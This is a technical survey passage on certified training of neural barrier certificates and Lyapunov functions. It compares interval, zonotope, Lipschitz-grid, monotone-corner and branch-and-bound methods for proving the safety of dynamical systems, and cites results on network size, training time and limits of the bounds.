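Kranzlmüller and colleagues justify using neural networks by citing the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But the Lie derivative depends on the function's slopes, which can be far off even when its values are close. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. Networks with smooth activation functions can approximate both a smooth function and its slopes, so if a certificate exists that satisfies every condition with some slack, a large enough network can represent one. The theorem does not specify how large the network must be, so an engineer cannot use it to determine whether eight hidden neurons are enough.

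Even a network that represents a certificate may have bounds too loose to prove it. The looseness depends on how the neurons are arranged as well as on the function they compute. The spike network from the first section has interval bounds of [−22, 22] over inputs from 0 to 1. The following network also has three neurons and computes exactly the same function:

g(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(9 − 20x) − ReLU(20x − 9))

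For x in [0, 1], the outputs of the two inner neurons lie in [0, 9] and [0, 11]. The outer neuron therefore receives values in [−19, 1] and returns values in [0, 1], which is the exact range. A single interval is now enough to prove that the output is at most 1.5, whereas for the original network, the proof required splitting the interval into many pieces.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for every continuous function on a closed and bounded domain, and any δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box in the domain are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box. Their construction cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and approximates each with a separate network. Clipping each network's output limits its error to the height of the slice. On any box, at most four slices contribute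 to the error, two at each end of the function's range on that box.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most common activation functions, including smooth ones such as the hyperbolic tangent. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) gives a version for rounded arithmetic.

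Baader and colleagues conclude that if training fails to find a network as accurate and certifiable as the theorem promises, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. That would mean loose bounds are never a fundamental obstacle. But the known constructions grow exponentially with the size of the domain, and Wang and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no efficient construction exists. They derive this from the difficulty of estimating the range of a network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Guessing 0.5 for both ends guarantees an error of at most 0.5, but guaranteeing any smaller error is harder than solving NP-complete problems.

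The theorem also covers only a function's values. A barrier certificate needs good bounds on its gradient too, so the theorem does not guarantee that some network can reach zero Lie-derivative loss without splitting.

### Limits of interval and convex bounds

Some results seem to contradict the approximation theorem. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider the inputs −2, 0 and 2, with the labels −1, +1 and −1. They show that no ReLU network has interval bounds that prove the correct sign on every box with a radius below 1 around each input.

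Such a network would have to output zero at −1 and at 1, where the regions for the two labels meet. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two inputs, the interval bounds on some strictly smaller box between them also contain that output. Some box strictly between −1 and 1 therefore has bounds that include zero, although all true outputs there would be positive. The same happens with the network g, which outputs 0.5 at both 0.425 and 0.475. On the smaller box from 0.4375 to 0.4625, its true outputs lie in [0.75, 1], but the interval bounds are [0.5, 1].

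The two theorems are compatible because the approximation theorem allows an error δ and a different network for each δ. The impossibility theorem requires one network to work for all radii below 1. As the radius approaches 1, the true output comes arbitrarily close to zero and leaves no room for error. For any fixed radius below 1, a suitable network exists. For a radius of 0.99, one can use

h(x) = s(100(x + 1)) + s(100(1 − x)) − 1.5,

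where s(z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(z)) limits z to the range from 0 to 1. The interval bounds are exactly 0.5 on the box around 0 and exactly −0.5 on the boxes around −2 and 2. A radius of 0.999 would need slopes of 1,000 instead of 100. In a barrier certificate, such steep slopes would make the gradient bounds much wider.

Depth also affects what interval bounds can prove. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, 2 apart, with alternating labels, and each is surrounded by a box of radius 0.5. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can classify all these boxes correctly, but Mirman and colleagues prove that with nine or more inputs, interval bounds cannot verify this for any such network, however wide. A deeper network may therefore help when a wider one doesn't.

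Tighter enclosures also have limits. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller et al., 2023) considers methods that enclose each neuron separately in a convex shape, as zonotopes do. It proves that, for every ReLU network that computes max(x, y), even the tightest such method gives inexact bounds on some box. This is surprising because max(x, y) never falls when x or y rises, so its values at two corners of a box give the exact range.

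Enclosing all the neurons of a layer together does not remove the problem. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows this with a small network. Its first layer maps the square [−1, 1]² to a triangle with two thin spikes, whose tips are at (2, 0) and (0, 2). From the first layer's output (u₁, u₂), the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which has a true minimum of 1. But any convex set that contains both tips also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the value is 0, so the lower bound cannot exceed 0.

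Splitting helps because it separates the tips. If we cut the input square at x₂ = 0, the best convex lower bound on each half is 2/3, and further cuts bring it closer to 1. Mao and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large without splitting, and that similar limits apply to the hyperbolic tangent. They also prove that exact bounds are possible after dividing the inputs into suitable convex pieces, or after adding neurons that leave the network's function unchanged.

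A barrier loss can reach zero despite these limits, because it needs only finitely many bounds and none of them has to be exact. If a smooth network satisfies all three conditions with some slack, bounds over sufficiently small pieces will prove that it does. The initial and unsafe sets may also need to be split into such pieces, which Kranzlmüller and colleagues do not do. If the remaining loss comes from one of these two sets, a finer cover of the zero-level set cannot remove it.

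### Tighter bounds can make training harder

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that image classifiers trained with interval bounds often achieve higher certified robustness than those trained with DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, or CROWN, which bounds each neuron between two lines. This is surprising because DeepZ and CROWN both give tighter bounds than intervals on ordinarily trained networks, and tighter bounds produce fewer false violations.

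*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) attributes the paradox to how the losses from tighter bounds respond to small changes in the weights, with jumps, kinks and high sensitivity. Sensitivity is a rough measure of how many local minima the loss has. Among the methods studied, only interval bounds gave a loss that was both continuous and insensitive.

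CROWN's choice of lines can make its bounds jump. For a ReLU neuron whose input z ranges from l to u, a common rule uses z as the lower line if u is greater than −l, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network's output is ReLU(z) − z, which is never negative, and z ranges from −1 to u. If u is slightly below 1, the lower line is 0 and the lower bound on the output is about −1. If u is slightly above 1, the lower line is z and the bound is 0. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move the bound by about 1, and the gradient does not reflect this jump.

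The zonotope method avoids this jump because the slope of its line changes continuously with l and u. But its tightness comes from cancellation, which depends on the exact ratio of the weights. Suppose the output is w₁β + w₂β, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1.1. Intervals give a half-width of |w₁| + |w₂| = 2.1, and moving either weight toward zero always reduces it. The zonotope gives |w₁ + w₂| = 0.1, which is 21 times tighter. A gradient step of size 0.1 raises both weights by 0.1, which changes their sum from −0.1 to 0.1. The next step changes it back, so training makes no progress at this step size.

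Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to them. This turns a jump in the loss into a slope that gradient descent can follow, but estimating the average takes extra evaluations of the loss. Other methods, such as SABR, make interval bounds tighter but unsound. Barrier training could use either approach to choose its steps, as long as the program tests the original, sound loss before it reports success.

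It is unclear how much the paradox affects barrier certificates. The evidence for it comes from image classifiers with hundreds of inputs or more, while the barrier benchmarks have at most nine inputs and rely on splitting. Kranzlmüller and colleagues did not compare zonotopes with intervals in training. In their experiments, finer splitting often raised the success rate, so tighter bounds did not generally do harm.

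### A limit on training and a fallback

Training is not guaranteed to end. Kranzlmüller and colleagues say that their appendix discusses convergence, but it does not. The algorithm would never stop on an unsafe system, so it needs a limit on epochs, like the one in their experiments on network size. A search for unsafe trajectories can run alongside training and end it early if it finds one.

A run that reaches the limit has often proved part of the property, so only the pieces with positive hinge terms remain unproved. The program should keep the network with the lowest loss, since the loss may jump just before the run ends.

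The first fallback is to freeze the network's weights and split the open pieces further. In the example with B(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 2, one split removed a false alarm that no gradient step could have removed. Splitting can be much finer at this stage because it happens only once. The hour or more estimated earlier for eight variables is far too slow for every epoch but may be acceptable for a final check.

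If splitting makes no further progress, an exact solver can check the remaining pieces. If it proves that the conditions hold there, the network is a valid certificate despite its positive loss. If it finds a state that violates a condition, training can continue with finer pieces around that state, as in the train-and-check cycle. The solver may also run out of time before doing either.

A last option is to prove safety without a network. Ratschan also proves that for a robustly safe system with a bounded set of safe states, a set of states reachable in finite time is enough to prove safety for all time. This set contains the states that trajectories can reach within some time t under small disturbances, plus those they can reach shortly afterwards under disturbances half as large. No trajectory can leave this set. Reachability tools such as CORA enclose such sets, but the necessary t is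 not known in advance.

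## Which other training losses certify a dynamical system at zero?

A sound loss is computed from finitely many numbers but proves a statement about infinitely many states, so it needs some fact that links the two. Kranzlmüller and colleagues use zonotope enclosures. A bound on how fast a function can change also works, as does a guarantee that raising a variable never lowers the result. Other methods build enclosures from linear bounds instead of zonotopes. The choice of link determines what an engineer must know about the system and how the amount of computation grows with the number of variables.

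### A grid and a bound on the slope

Suppose that g(x) ≤ 0 must hold at every state, and that g changes by at most L times the distance between two states. Choose grid points so that every state lies within a distance δ of one of them. If g(p) ≤ −L·δ at every grid point p, then any state x with nearest grid point p satisfies

g(x) ≤ g(p) + L·δ ≤ 0.

A loss that sums max(0, g(p) + L·δ) over the grid is therefore sound. For the spike network and its eleven samples, the slack L·δ is 20·0.05 = 1. The loss is zero for the true property "at most 1.5", while each hinge term is 0.5 for the false property "at most 0.5".

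A barrier certificate needs one more step, because its zero-level set usually passes between the grid points. Any state where B is zero lies within δ of a grid point where |B| ≤ L·δ, where L now bounds the slope of B. It is therefore enough to check the Lie derivative at the grid points that satisfy |B| ≤ L·δ, with a separate slack.

Take the system in which every state moves straight towards the origin, now with n variables. The state space is [0, 4]ⁿ, the initial set is [0.5, 0.9]ⁿ and the unsafe set is [2, 3]ⁿ. Let B be the average of the variables minus 1. If distance means the largest difference in any one variable, B and its Lie derivative both have a slope of at most 1. With δ = 0.4, the Lie derivative is at most −0.6 at the grid points near the zero-level set. Adding the slack of 0.4 and a margin of 0.1 gives at most −0.1, so the hinge terms are zero. The initial and unsafe sets need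 only one point each, at their centres.

This grid has five points along each axis, or 5ⁿ points for n variables. That is 25 points for two variables, 390,625 for eight and about 95 trillion for twenty. With two variables, two boxes were enough for the zonotope method.

The slope bound is another difficulty. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite L, but training by gradient descent leaves its value unknown. For the spike network, adding up the absolute values of the output weights gives a simple upper bound of 80, while the true value is 20. A bound four times too high requires a grid four times as fine, which in eight dimensions means 65,536 times as many points. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) adds that even a perfect L is pessimistic, because using it means assuming the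 worst possible change between any two samples.

With a neural controller, several such constants multiply. In discrete time, where the system jumps from one state to the next, a barrier condition compares B at the next state with B now. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) derives the slack

τ·L_B·(1 + L_f·(1 + L_π)),

where τ is the distance to the nearest grid point and the other constants bound the slopes of B, the dynamics f and the controller π. With L_B = 1, L_f = 1.1 and L_π = 10, the slack is 13.1 times τ.

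If f is unknown, L_f can't be computed from it. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) suggests sampling many pairs of states and estimating a lower bound on L_f from them, but a proof needs an upper bound. If the estimate is too small, so is the slack, and a zero loss proves nothing between the samples. The paper states its guarantee with a confidence level and notes that its bound increases exponentially with the dimension.

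*Formally Verified Neural Network Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems* (Anand and Zamani, 2023) combines slope bounds with neural certificates and controllers for discrete-time systems whose equations are unknown. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) tests that method on a model of interacting populations. With two populations, the method took 86 seconds and a million samples. With three, it used 64 million samples and did not converge within 12 hours. With 50, it ran out of memory.

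Training can also make the slope bound worse. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) trains functions on a grid of 121 × 121 points to prove that neighbouring trajectories approach each other. With a fixed margin of 0.05, training stalled in 19 of 20 runs because the proof required a larger margin. Tying the margin to the current slope bound made all 20 runs diverge, because training towards a larger margin increased the bound, which in turn increased the required margin. In the worst run, the bound grew by a factor of 9.9 million.

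A finer grid reduces the slack without changing the function, but halving δ takes 2ⁿ times as many points. One can also limit the slope of the certificate during training, an approach that *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes for a related kind of barrier function. This makes L known, but the function must then change sign between the initial and unsafe sets without becoming steep.

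### Two corners for a whole box

Alavi and colleagues use an ordering of states instead of slope. State x is below state y if no variable is larger in x than in y. A discrete-time system with update map f is monotone if f(x) is below f(y) whenever x is below y. Traffic on a simple road model is monotone because extra cars now never lead to fewer cars later. A differentiable f on a box is monotone exactly when none of its partial derivatives is negative anywhere on the box.

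Suppose B also preserves the order. Let a be the corner of a box where every variable is smallest, and b the corner where every variable is largest. Then every state x in the box satisfies

B(x) ≥ B(a) and B(f(x)) ≤ B(f(b)).

Two corners therefore give all the bounds that the proof needs over the box, regardless of the number of variables or how steep f is. As the first section described, the same is true of networks without negative weights, whose largest and smallest outputs over a box occur at two of its corners.

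In discrete time, thresholds take the place of the Lie derivative. Choose three numbers c₁ < c₂ < c₃ and require that

- B is at most c₁ on the initial set
- B is at least c₃ on the unsafe set
- if B(x) is at most c₂, then B(f(x)) is at most c₂ too.

A trajectory from the initial set then starts below c₂, stays there and never reaches c₃. Alavi and colleagues relax the third condition by looking K steps ahead. If B is at most c₂ at K consecutive states, it must be at most c₂ at the next one. To compensate, B must be at most c₁ at the first K states of every trajectory from the initial set.

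To build the loss, cover the state space with boxes. Let M(x) be the largest value of B over the first K states of the trajectory from x, counting x itself, and let fᴷ(x) be the state after K steps. The loss adds up the following terms:

- for each box that covers part of the initial set, max(0, M(b) − c₁)²
- for each box that covers part of the unsafe set, max(0, c₃ − B(a))²
- for each box with M(a) ≤ c₂, max(0, B(fᴷ(b)) − c₂)².

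Alavi and colleagues prove that the system is safe if this loss is zero. The first two conditions follow directly from the corners. For the third, suppose that B is at most c₂ at the first K states from some x in a box. The trajectory from a stays below the one from x, so M(a) is also at most c₂, and the loss includes the third term for this box. That term is zero, so B(fᴷ(b)) ≤ c₂. Since fᴷ(x) is below fᴷ(b), B(fᴷ(x)) ≤ c₂ too. The gaps between the thresholds serve the same purpose as the margin ε.

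The loss uses f only to simulate trajectories from corners, so the method needs a simulator of f but not a formula for it. For a system with disturbances, it simulates trajectories from the upper corners with the largest disturbances and from the lower corners with the smallest. Another version trains a second monotone network as the controller, together with B.

If the unsafe set is upper-closed, so that every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe, then every safe system has a monotone certificate. One such certificate sets B to c₁ at every state below some reachable state and to a value above c₃ everywhere else. Excessive traffic density and drug concentration meet this condition, but an obstacle on a road does not, because positions beyond it are safe.

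### The Max-Monotone network

The two corners prove something only if the certificate preserves order exactly. Nonnegative weights ensure this, but with ReLU they can produce only convex functions. Alavi and colleagues therefore take the minimum of several branches. One branch starts from the largest of the state's variables. Each of the others computes several weighted sums with nonnegative weights and keeps the largest. A small monotone network then processes the single number in each branch. Every step preserves order, so the certificate does too throughout training.

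Max-Monotone networks can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes. The proof uses one branch per grid point, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension, but three branches were enough in the experiments. These included a model with 2,000 populations and a road with 1,000 segments. The Max-Monotone network took 62 seconds on the first and 542 seconds on the second, while two other monotone architectures with about the same number of parameters did not succeed on either within 12 hours.

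The largest system is a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators, with connections taken from a model of a power grid. Training took 787 seconds and 13,666 samples. FOSSIL, which ran on a different computer, did not converge within 12 hours on any of the large benchmarks, and the method of Anand and Zamani ran out of memory. Neither baseline uses monotonicity, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of that extra knowledge rather than the quality of the training methods.

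### A hundred steps or 103,000 boxes

An example with a two-segment road shows what looking ahead can achieve. The traffic density on each segment ranges from 0 to 50, starts at 10 or less, and is unsafe above 40. Alavi and colleagues use four boxes: the initial set, the square [0, 40]², and one box for congestion on each segment.

With K = 1, these boxes cannot prove safety. The third condition applies to the square because its lower corner (0, 0) is an initial state. In one step, the upper corner (40, 40) moves to about (41.7, 37.5), where the first density is unsafe. B must be at least c₃ at this unsafe state, but the third condition requires it to be at most c₂.

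With K = 100, the same boxes are enough. From (40, 40), the first segment fills up to a density of about 46 before it starts to clear, and after 100 steps both densities are near 20. B exceeds c₂ along the way, but this doesn't matter because no initial state is that congested. Alavi and colleagues trained a certificate in 0.05 seconds with the thresholds 5, 9.5 and 10. One can also construct a certificate by hand by dividing the larger of the two densities by 4.

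Without lookahead, their refinement procedure split the state space into 103,000 boxes before it found a certificate. That number is due more to the procedure than to the difficulty of the problem. Suppose some state p lies above all initial states, no state below p is unsafe, and f(p) is below p. Then every trajectory from the initial set stays below p forever, because x below p implies f(x) below f(p). Here p = (20, 20) moves to (19.8, 20), so a single simulator query proves the road safe.

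The same shortcut solves the two headline benchmarks. On the road with 1,000 segments, a density of 10 everywhere passes the test even at the largest permitted inflow. The density in the first segment falls slightly, and every other segment passes on as many cars as it receives. Training used 151,001 samples for this road. For the oscillators, the controller can do nothing. If all 13,659 oscillators start at the highest initial phase, they exert no pull on each other and stay at that phase. By monotonicity, oscillators that start at lower phases stay below it. The number of variables in these benchmarks is therefore a poor measure of their difficulty. A model of protein production with up to 1,000 sites is a better test, because its randomly chosen rates rule out such a uniform state.

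### Conditions for a linear number of queries

Alavi and colleagues prove that the number of simulator queries grows at most linearly with the number of variables n. They assume that the number of boxes does not depend on n, which removes the usual source of exponential growth. To keep the number of boxes fixed during training, they shrink boxes instead of splitting them. If B is at least c₃ at some point on an edge that starts at a box's lower corner, it is also at least c₃ at every state in the box above that point, so the method can cut off this part of the box.

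The benchmarks do not quite meet the assumption. In the main comparisons, the new method's sample counts all equal n + 1 + 3K, which fits one initial box, one box for the remaining safe states and n unsafe boxes, one for each variable that may exceed its limit. The extra boxes add little computation, because the loss for an unsafe box requires only evaluating B at one corner, with no simulation.

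The proof also treats the largest K as a constant, but Alavi and colleagues used K = 2,500 for 500 protein-production sites and K = 5,000 for 1,000. A longer chain probably needs more steps to settle. Training time rose nearly fourfold, from about 3,700 to 14,100 seconds, when the number of sites doubled.

A zero loss cannot check two assumptions. The first is that the unknown f is monotone. Finitely many queries cannot establish this, so it has to follow from physical knowledge. The second is the use of a discrete-time model. Because the model moves in steps, the proof does not cover a real machine's state between them.

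Alavi and colleagues argue that monotonicity is not a narrow assumption, because one can embed any system in a larger monotone one. Such embeddings typically track a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and these bounds are loose in the same way as the intervals around the rotating box in the first section. The larger system may therefore be unsafe even when the original is safe.

### Certified training for Lyapunov functions

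Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train a controller together with a Lyapunov function V. Such a function is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. It proves that the system converges to the target, as when a drone settles into a hover. The guarantee covers the region of attraction, here the states in a given box where V is below a threshold ρ. The system runs in discrete time, and its dynamics f must be known.

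The construction of V guarantees the first two properties, which leaves the decrease for training to achieve. At every state in the box, either V is at least ρ, or the next state lies in the box and has a value of V at most 1 − κ times the current one, for a fixed κ > 0. Shi and colleagues express the violation as

g(x) = min(ρ − V(x), D(x)),

where D(x) adds up hinge terms for an insufficient decrease and for leaving the box. The property holds if g(x) ≤ 0 everywhere. The minimum encodes the "or", as in ART.

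Linear bound propagation, the technique behind CROWN, gives an upper bound u on g over each piece of the box. After each epoch, the program halves every piece whose bound is still positive. It tries a cut along each dimension and keeps the one that gives the two halves the lowest total loss. The training loss includes max(0, u + ε) for each piece, a penalty on violations found by gradient search, and a term that rewards a large region of attraction. Without that last term, training could make V larger than ρ almost everywhere, so that the proof of convergence would cover almost no states.

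As printed, this loss cannot reach zero, because D(x) is never negative. This makes g at least zero at every state in the region of attraction, so each piece that contains such a state adds at least ε to the loss. The relevant test is whether u ≤ 0 on each piece. Shi and colleagues report the share of pieces that pass this test, then run a separate verifier, α,β-CROWN, on the rest. The table shows four of their nine settings.

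| System | Variables | Training time | Pieces at the end | Proved by training | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 1.7 min | 68,686 | 99.9993% | 1.8 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 48.7 min | 3.8 million | 99.95% | 2.7 s |
| Planar drone, known state | 6 | 1.5 h | 29.0 million | 95.6% | 49 s |
| Planar drone, estimated state | 8 | 2.0 h | 20.4 million | 94.0% | 0.8 h |

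The verifier completed the proof in all nine settings using the fallback from the previous section, which freezes the weights and splits the open pieces further. On the largest system, it took 0.8 hours when it reused the pieces from training and had not finished after 12 hours without them.

Yang and colleagues' earlier method trained on counterexamples, and its networks took 1.1 and 8.9 hours to verify for the two drone problems. The new regions of attraction are also 16 and 164 times as large as that method's. For the eight-variable problem, however, the region fills only about 0.1% of the box, the same share as a smaller box with 43% of the width in every direction.

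These numbers also show how splitting limits the method. In eight dimensions, a uniform grid of 20.4 million pieces has only about eight slices per dimension. The verifier then examined 2.7 billion subproblems, equivalent to about 15 slices per dimension. Shi and colleagues list the low dimension of their systems as a limitation and suggest splitting at the neurons inside the network as well as at its inputs.

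*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a certificate that is valid once the loss is zero, without a further check, even when a neural controller trains alongside it. Its method, Hard-SAT, divides the state space into pieces and trains on bounds for each piece. The systems are stochastic differential equations, in which random noise continually pushes the state. No certificate can rule out every bad outcome in such systems, so a reach-avoid certificate gives a lower bound on the probability that the system reaches a target without first entering an unsafe region.

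### The four routes compared

The table compares these methods with the zonotope method of Kranzlmüller and colleagues. The methods solve different problems under different assumptions, so the system sizes do not rank them.

| Link to all states | Required knowledge of f | What the loss proves | Largest system shown | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | A way to enclose f on each piece | At zero, no trajectory reaches the unsafe set without leaving the state space | 9 variables with an affine certificate, 4 with hidden neurons | Pieces that cover the zero-level set |
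| Grid and slope bound | Values at the grid points and a true upper bound on the slope | At zero, the barrier conditions hold at every state | 2 variables, in the tests by Alavi and colleagues | Grid points, exponential in the dimension |
| Corners of boxes | A simulator, and the certainty that f is monotone | At zero, no trajectory is in an upper-closed unsafe set at any time step | 13,659 variables | Boxes, and simulations K steps long |
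| Linear bounds with splitting | A formula for f in discrete time | Convergence to the target, once the bound on every piece is at most zero | 8 variables | Millions of pieces and a final verifier |
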